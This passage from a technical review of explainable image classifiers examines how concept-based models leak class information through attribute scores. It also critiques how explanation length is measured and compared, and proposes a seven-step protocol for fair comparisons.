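In the experiment with InternVL3.5, the new labels made the bird attributes much harder to predict. M-CBM's score for ranking photographs with an attribute above those without it fell from 90% to 74%, where guessing gives 50%. Yet its average accuracy on species barely fell, from 74.18% to 74.02%. De Santis and colleagues suggest that leakage may be the reason. Separating 200 species may require much less information than separating ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so even poorly defined attributes could carry enough.

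### Few attributes, but the right ones

If people have labelled the attributes in each photograph, researchers can check directly whether a short list is correct. Clarity, the measure that Panousis and Marcos also compared with people's trust, combines sparsity (S, the share of the dictionary left out), precision (P, the share of listed attributes that are correct) and accuracy (A):

Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A)

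This is a harmonic mean, so it stays low if any of the three is low. The table compares two classifiers of 200 bird species. Both select attributes for each photograph in the same way, from the same dictionary of 312, but the first gets its attribute scores from CLIP and the second learned them from human labels.

| Source of the scores | Accuracy | Attributes listed, on average | Precision | Clarity |
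|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.4% | About 14 | 18.2% | 0.38 |
| Human labels | 77.5% | About 11 | 53.8% | 0.72 |

These models are nearly equal in accuracy and explanation length, but fewer than one in five of the attributes the CLIP model lists are correct. CLIP is also poor at detecting these attributes. It ranked photographs with a given attribute above photographs without it only about 57% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The model can still recognise the species because its final layer learned which classes go with CLIP's scores, whatever the scores measure. Panousis and Marcos treat such wrong but useful attributes as a sign of leakage.

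Getting the attributes right can also lower a model's accuracy. The most accurate bird model tested reached 83.2%, 5.7 points more than the model with the highest Clarity. But it listed about 51 attributes per photograph, and only 15.3% of them were correct. For scenes, learning the scores from human labels raised precision from 13.1% to 34.5% but lowered accuracy from 62.0% to 56.4%.

When Panousis and Marcos made the same model more selective, its shorter lists were generally more precise, but this pattern did not hold between models. A Label-free CBM listed about 12 attributes per bird with 17% precision, while an ordinary concept bottleneck model listed about 20 with 65% precision. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Label-free CBM, because Panousis and Marcos replaced its usual vocabulary with the 312 annotated attributes so that they could check the attributes it listed.

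Clarity is a poor measure of list length. With a dictionary of 312 attributes, a list of 5 has a sparsity of 0.98 and a list of 30 has 0.90. If the model trained on human labels kept its precision and accuracy, lengthening its lists from 5 to 30 attributes would lower its Clarity only from 0.72 to about 0.71. Panousis and Marcos found that leaving sparsity out of the formula did not change how their models ranked. Precision is the more useful part of Clarity and is easier to interpret when reported separately.

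### How much a score gives away

Precision can also miss leakage because it measures only whether a score correctly indicates that an attribute is present. The exact value of a correct score can still reveal the class.

Suppose a bird is a jay if it has a blue wing patch, a pink body or both, and each attribute occurs independently in half of all birds. A network scores "blue wing patch" at 0.9 when the patch is there. When it is missing, the score is 0.3 for birds with a pink body and 0.1 for the rest. If scores above 0.5 count as "present", the network is always right about the patch. But a final layer that receives the exact score can classify a bird with a score of 0.3 as a jay, although 0.3 should only mean "no blue wing patch".

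*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* introduces a measure of this excess, the concepts-task leakage score (CTL). For one attribute it is

CTL = I(score, class)/H(class) − I(true attribute, class)/H(class), or 0 if the result is negative.

H(class) is the entropy of the class, the uncertainty about the class before anyone looks at the bird. I is the mutual information, the part of this uncertainty that disappears once the score or the true attribute is known. In the example, three quarters of the birds are jays, so the entropy is 0.81 bits. Knowing whether the patch is there removes 0.31 bits, or 38% of the uncertainty. Knowing the exact score removes all of it, so the CTL is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62.

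The interconcept leakage score (ICL) does the same for pairs of attributes. It is positive if two attributes' scores share more information than the true attributes do.

The paper tests whether the scores detect a real problem by replacing a model's predicted attributes with the true ones. This should help a model that uses the attributes as named, but it can harm one that depends on leaked information. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the CTL and the resulting loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. On birds it was 0.72, compared with 0.44 for an older leakage measure called OIS.

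Ordinary accuracy figures can fail to show leakage at all. Two models of simple three-dimensional shapes both predicted every attribute and class correctly, to within rounding. When the true attributes replaced the predicted ones, one model lost no accuracy, while the other scored 67 points below a final layer trained on the true attributes. The second model also had higher CTL and ICL.

### Does a shorter list reduce leakage?

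A small NEC limits how much leaked information the final layer can use. This is more exact than saying that it reduces leakage, as Srivastava and colleagues do because random attributes become less accurate as the NEC falls. In VLG-CBM and M-CBM, the attribute scores are fixed before the final layer is trained, so removing weights cannot change the information in the scores. The formula for the CTL doesn't include the final layer's weights either, so the CTL of these models, averaged over the whole dictionary, is the same at an NEC of 5 as at an NEC of 500.

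The limit works well when each score leaks a little and the classifier needs many of them to identify the class, but not when one score reveals the class, as "bird pizza" did. De Santis and colleagues likewise conclude that controlling the NCC does not eliminate leakage, since models with random names remain far more accurate than guessing.

Shortening lists by shrinking the dictionary can increase leakage if the network learns the attributes and the classes together. A network that lacks an attribute it needs can reduce its training loss by encoding the missing information in the scores of the others. In the leakage experiments, removing a large part of the dictionary increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Concept embedding models are an extreme case. They represent each attribute by a list of numbers instead of a single score, and their accuracy on birds stayed essentially the same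 after researchers removed up to 90% of the attributes.

A linear final layer can have a similar effect, because it cannot represent a rule such as "a red crown counts only with a striped wing". When the true rule was not linear, leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons, presumably because the network encoded the missing combinations in the attribute scores.

One way to prevent leakage is to train the final layer on the true attributes and round every predicted score to 0 or 1 before passing it to that layer. Models built this way had CTL and ICL scores close to zero, but they cannot make up for missing attributes. A final layer trained on the true attributes identified every species correctly with the full bird dictionary, but was 83.6% accurate with the reduced one. If a model with the same reduced dictionary and kind of final layer reached 90% accuracy, leakage would be the likely explanation.

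This check requires human labels for every attribute, but Label-free CBM, VLG-CBM and M-CBM were designed to work without them. For such models, training a second version with random names is a rough substitute if both versions use lists of the same length.

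## Comparing explanation methods fairly

Schrodi and colleagues report that their TopK model uses an average of 42 attributes per ImageNet photograph, compared with 4,238 for Label-free CBM and about 3,019 for VLG-CBM. VLG-CBM's count is this high even though they trained it to have an average of only five non-zero weights per class.

Both figures for VLG-CBM are right, because five is the count for one class and 3,019 is the count across all 1,000 classes. The unrounded average is 3,018.97, which suggests that nearly every photograph had the same count. VLG-CBM's active count therefore depends mainly on the table of weights and hardly at all on the photograph.

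Someone who asks "why this class?" only has to inspect the attributes that contribute to that class, about five in VLG-CBM. For the TopK model, Schrodi and colleagues report the coverage count at 95% for the predicted class, which averages 4.95. They do not report it for VLG-CBM, but it cannot exceed the number of weights for the predicted class, so it should average about five or less. The two models are therefore about equally concise for this question, although their active counts differ by a factor of 72.

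The same thing happens within a single design. The next table compares the TopK model with a version that has no selection step:

| Images | Active count without selection | Active count with TopK | Coverage count without selection | Coverage count with TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 3,000 | 42.0 | 8.79 | 4.95 |
| Birds | 200 | 64.2 | 5.79 | 5.25 |
| Scenes | 1,825 | 162.0 | 46.1 | 24.7 |

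On birds, selection removed two thirds of the active attributes but shortened the list for the predicted class by only half an attribute. Most of the removed attributes had contributed very little to that class.

"Why not another class?" usually takes more attributes to answer. For a single rival, the calculation is a subtraction (leaving out any constants):

score of "jay" − score of "magpie" = sum of activation × (weight for "jay" − weight for "magpie")

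An attribute with the same weight for both classes does not affect the difference between their scores. Two average classes in VLG-CBM have ten weights between them, so the reader has at most about ten attributes to inspect. In the invented jay photograph, covering 95% of the contributions takes five attributes for "jay" alone and six for the difference, which brings in the black tail and the white belly.

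The difference between 3,019 and 42 matters only to someone who wants to know why the classifier did not predict any of the other 999 classes, such as a developer studying the whole model.

### Why FLINT had only one competitor

Parekh and colleagues compared FLINT with several other methods on accuracy or fidelity, but they could compare its conciseness curve only with SENN's. The curve is based on relevance, so it requires a method that multiplies activations by weights.

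LIME and VIBI select a preset number of patches, so a curve for VIBI would mostly reflect its preset of 20. PrototypeDNN, another method in the accuracy comparison, explains a decision by the input's similarity to learned examples, called prototypes. It multiplies the input's distance from each prototype by a weight and adds the results. The closest prototype has a distance near zero and contributes almost nothing to the sum, so a relevance threshold would drop the example that best explains the decision.

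SENN has attributes, activations and weights. To help make its comparison with FLINT fair, Parekh and colleagues gave both systems the same number of attributes and the same number of passes through the training images, and averaged three trained models of each. SENN's longer lists don't come from a weaker L1 penalty, since its penalty was 2.56 times as strong as FLINT's, although the same strength can have different effects in different networks.

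However, the two methods used different networks. For the sketches and small photographs, SENN used the design from its own paper with default settings, while FLINT used a more modern design with settings that FLINT's designers had tuned. SENN was also less accurate than FLINT's interpreter on two of the four image sets. The curves therefore do not show how long SENN's lists would be if it were as accurate as FLINT.

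A more serious problem is that the same count means different things in the two systems. In a separate test, Parekh and colleagues shuffled the activations among the attributes, so that "red crown" might receive the activation of "webbed feet". The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each system lost:

| Images | SENN | FLINT's interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.5 | 87.6 |
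| Clothing | 10.9 | 76.6 |
| Small photographs | 17.5 | 74.4 |
| Sketches | 0.3 | 74.9 |

This can leave SENN's decision unchanged because SENN computes new weights for every image. Suppose it gives three attributes a weight of 1.0 each for "jay" and −1.0 each for "magpie". Activations of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 then add up to 3.5 for "jay" in any order. All three attributes have a relevance above 0.2, so the count is 3, but the weights already determine the class, regardless of which attribute has which activation. On the digits and sketches, SENN's count is therefore a poor guide to what a person would learn from the list, whether the list is long or short.

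### A path through a tree and a table of weights

A more recent comparison went wrong in a different way. *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses a robot arm's next action, such as opening a microwave. A network scores attributes of the scene, such as "bread inside microwave", and a decision tree tests one score at a time against a threshold until it reaches an action. Wen and colleagues compared the tree with a sparse linear model that used the same attribute scores. This is a good control because any difference between the two models must come from how they use those scores.

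The table gives averages for the four tasks. The last column comes from a separate test and shows how many of its most important attributes the linear model needed to regain its performance when all the others were removed.

| Task | Tests on the tree's path for one decision | Attributes on any path the tree took in testing | Attributes with a weight in the linear model | Non-zero weights per action in the linear model | Attributes the linear model needed |
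|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing fruit and snacks | 3.2 | 5.4 | 16.0 | 15.7 | 7 |
| Heating bread | 3.8 | 5.6 | 11.0 | 19.0 | Nearly all 11 |
| Preparing cola | 4.1 | 8.4 | 14.0 | 17.3 | About 12 |
| Brewing coffee | 5.8 | 14.0 | 13.4 | 18.7 | 15 |

Wen and colleagues conclude that the tree's explanations are more compact. But the path length covers one decision, while the weights per action cover every decision the linear model could make, including weights too small to matter in a given scene. It would be fairer to compare the path length with the linear model's coverage count for each decision, or with its smallest sufficient set. For fruit and snacks, the linear model has weights on 16 attributes but needs only seven, which is much closer to the tree's 5.4.

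The units also differ. Heating bread has only 11 attributes, but each action has 19 weights because both models receive the scores from the previous step as well as the current one. "Bread inside microwave" can therefore count twice. For coffee, the linear model cannot need 15 attributes if it uses 13.4 on average, unless the two figures are based on different ways of counting attributes or on different runs.

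One advantage of the tree is that once the scores on its path are fixed, no other attribute can change the decision, so the path is always a sufficient set. However, a reader has to check each score against a threshold. In one example, the bread was in the microwave, but the attribute "bread inside microwave" scored 0.555, just below the threshold of 0.578, so the tree chose to open the microwave instead of closing it. A person who saw that attribute on the list and looked at the picture would have found nothing wrong.

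The models also differed in performance, measured by how far each got through a task before its first wrong choice. The linear model completed 100% of the fruit and snacks task on average, compared with 94.9% for the tree, but the tree did better on the other three tasks. Both did badly on coffee, where the tree completed 37.1% and the linear model 18.2%. The tree probably gives shorter explanations for most of these tasks, but the published counts do not show how much shorter.

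### Scores that cannot become counts

Many explanation methods produce a saliency map, which marks each part of an image by how much it mattered to the decision. In *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) measure how focused a map is by dividing its largest value by its average. They first rescale the map to run from 0 to 1, so the score is 1 divided by the average. On bird photographs, the popular method Grad-CAM scored 5.28 and another method, Ablation CAM, scored 8.54.

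A higher score means a smaller marked area, measured in fully marked squares, but not necessarily fewer attributes. If seven squares in a map of 49 have a value of 1 and the rest are 0, the average is 1/7 and the score is 7. If one square has a value of 1, twelve have 0.5 and the rest are 0, the total is again 7, so the score is the same with 13 squares marked. Dividing 49 by the score gives the marked area. That area doesn't determine the number of attributes, because seven squares might cover a single long tail or seven separate markings, and one square on the head might contain a red crown and a white cheek.

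The score also depends on the map's contrast. When Gomez and colleagues changed the contrast of one saliency map, the score changed, even though the order of the map's values and the classifier's decision stayed the same. For networks that produce several maps per image, they scored only the first, so evidence in the other maps did not affect the score. They present the score as a complement to other measures and say that its value to users still needs testing.

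Toolkits for evaluating explanations mostly report scores of this kind. Quantus is one of the best known, and *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) reports that it sorts its measures into six groups, including faithfulness, robustness and complexity. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) uses three measures of complexity: the Gini index, the entropy of the map, and "effective complexity", which is the number of values above a threshold. Only effective complexity is a count, and for a saliency map it counts pixels or regions. The benchmark also adjusted the settings of its measures for each dataset when the scores failed to separate the methods, so counts from different datasets may not be comparable.

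Metric names are also unreliable. In *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, "effective complexity" is the smallest number of top-ranked features sufficient to influence the output. This differs from the number of values above a threshold, and measuring it requires running the model. *DocXEval* also reports the share of features above a threshold, but the count this represents depends on the total number of features. For example, 5% is 1 feature out of 20 or 50 out of 1,000.

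The toolkit *BEExAI* (2024) rescales entropy to run from 0 to 1. If it divides by the largest possible entropy, the same score of 0.5 corresponds to 10 equally strong features out of 100 or to 100 out of 10,000.

These measures can penalise a one-attribute explanation. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, gives the example of a forest that fills nearly the whole picture. An accurate map marks nearly everything, so it scores as complex on the Gini index, although a person could describe the evidence as "forest". *NObSP* (2026), which presents another explanation method, concludes that no single measure is neutral across types of explanation, so it reports several and states their biases. That is sensible, but several pixel scores still do not give an attribute count.

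### A protocol for comparing lists

The failures above suggest seven requirements for a fair comparison:

1. Use the same unit and the same dictionary size. Percentages do not correct for a difference in size. On birds, Label-free CBM used 99.95% of its dictionary and VLG-CBM used 98.66%, so VLG-CBM looks slightly more concise. But it used 662 attributes, compared with 212 for Label-free CBM. Someone should also inspect a sample of the attributes, because one entry can cover several things. When Schrodi and colleagues looked at 100 of theirs, 12 had mixed meanings.
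2. Ask the same question of both methods. A count for the predicted class, a count for that class against its nearest rival, and a count for the whole model are all useful, but VLG-CBM's 5 and 3,019 show what happens when they are mixed. For one decision, the first two are usually the right choice.
3. Show the whole curve, with the count at every threshold or every share of the contributions. A single figure can reverse a ranking. On ImageNet, Schrodi and colleagues' ReLU version had more active attributes than TopK (47.8 against 42.0) but needed fewer to cover 95% of the predicted class (3.83 against 4.95).
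4. Report the spread across inputs as well as the mean. The TopK model typically used a single attribute to recognise a goldfish or a jigsaw puzzle, but about 13 for a golden retriever. Training runs vary too. When Parekh and colleagues changed the point at which FLINT's extra training losses began, from the third pass to as late as the tenth, the average count on small photographs moved between 1.9 and 2.6 with no clear trend. A difference of half an attribute between two single runs therefore proves little.
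5. Match the methods on accuracy, or on fidelity if they explain an existing classifier. Otherwise, a method can shorten its lists by making more mistakes, and a comparison like the one between FLINT and SENN cannot separate the two effects.
6. Repeat the comparison with random attributes at the same list lengths. Schrodi and colleagues did this for TopK. With random attributes, accuracy fell quickly as they allowed fewer per photograph, while it stayed high with the attributes they had discovered. The short lists are therefore the ones where accuracy gives some evidence that the attributes matter. In longer lists, even "bird pizza" can do well.
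7. Test the lists on people, using a task such as predicting the model's output. The test should include every method in the comparison and should also vary the length of the lists within each method. Schrodi and colleagues asked people about TopK and Label-free CBM but left out VLG-CBM because its explanations looked similar to Label-free CBM's, so the preference they found does not directly apply to VLG-CBM.

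Meeting the first five requirements takes only the models and some computing time. The sixth requires retraining. The seventh takes the most resources, so it makes sense to leave it until the others have ruled out meaningless comparisons.

### Two methods whose curves cross

Suppose researchers want to compare two bird classifiers, A and B. Both use the same dictionary of 200 named attributes, and the researchers have tuned both to 75% accuracy. They count attributes for the predicted class.

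In half of the photographs, the bird is in full view, and A has two contributions, of 8.0 and 2.0. In the other half, leaves hide part of the bird, and A has contributions of 5.0 and 2.0 plus thirty of 0.1 each. B always has eight contributions of 1.25. Every total is 10, which makes the coverage counts easy to check:

| Share of the total to cover | A, bird in full view | A, bird partly hidden | A, average | B, every photograph |
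|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 80% | 1 | 12 | 6.5 | 7 |
| 90% | 2 | 22 | 12 | 8 |
| 95% | 2 | 27 | 14.5 | 8 |

The average curves cross between 80% and 90% of the evidence. Method A is more concise if the reader is satisfied with most of the evidence, and method B if the reader wants nearly all of it. The choice of cutoff could therefore make either method appear more concise.

The average for A is also misleading, because no photograph needs 14.5 attributes. A needs two when the bird is in full view and 27 when it is partly hidden, and people probably want an explanation most for the partly hidden birds. How many of the 27 they need depends on the nearest rival's score. If the rival scores 6.0, A's two largest contributions are enough, because they total 7.0. If it scores 8.5, people also need 16 of the small contributions.

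The researchers then retrain both models with random attributes, keeping the lists equally long. A's accuracy falls only from 75% to 71%, while B's falls to 38%. A's accuracy is therefore hardly any evidence that its real attributes match their names, though this doesn't prove that they are meaningless.

Finally, the researchers hide the class names and ask people to pick which of four birds the model predicted. People are right 40% of the time with A's lists and 70% with B's, compared with 25% by guessing. At the rate measured in the scene experiment, checking B's eight attributes takes seven or eight seconds longer than checking A's two, which is little extra time for anyone who wants to understand the decision. Yet if the researchers had used a relevance threshold of 0.2 and no other test, they would have published only the counts, two attributes for A and eight for B.
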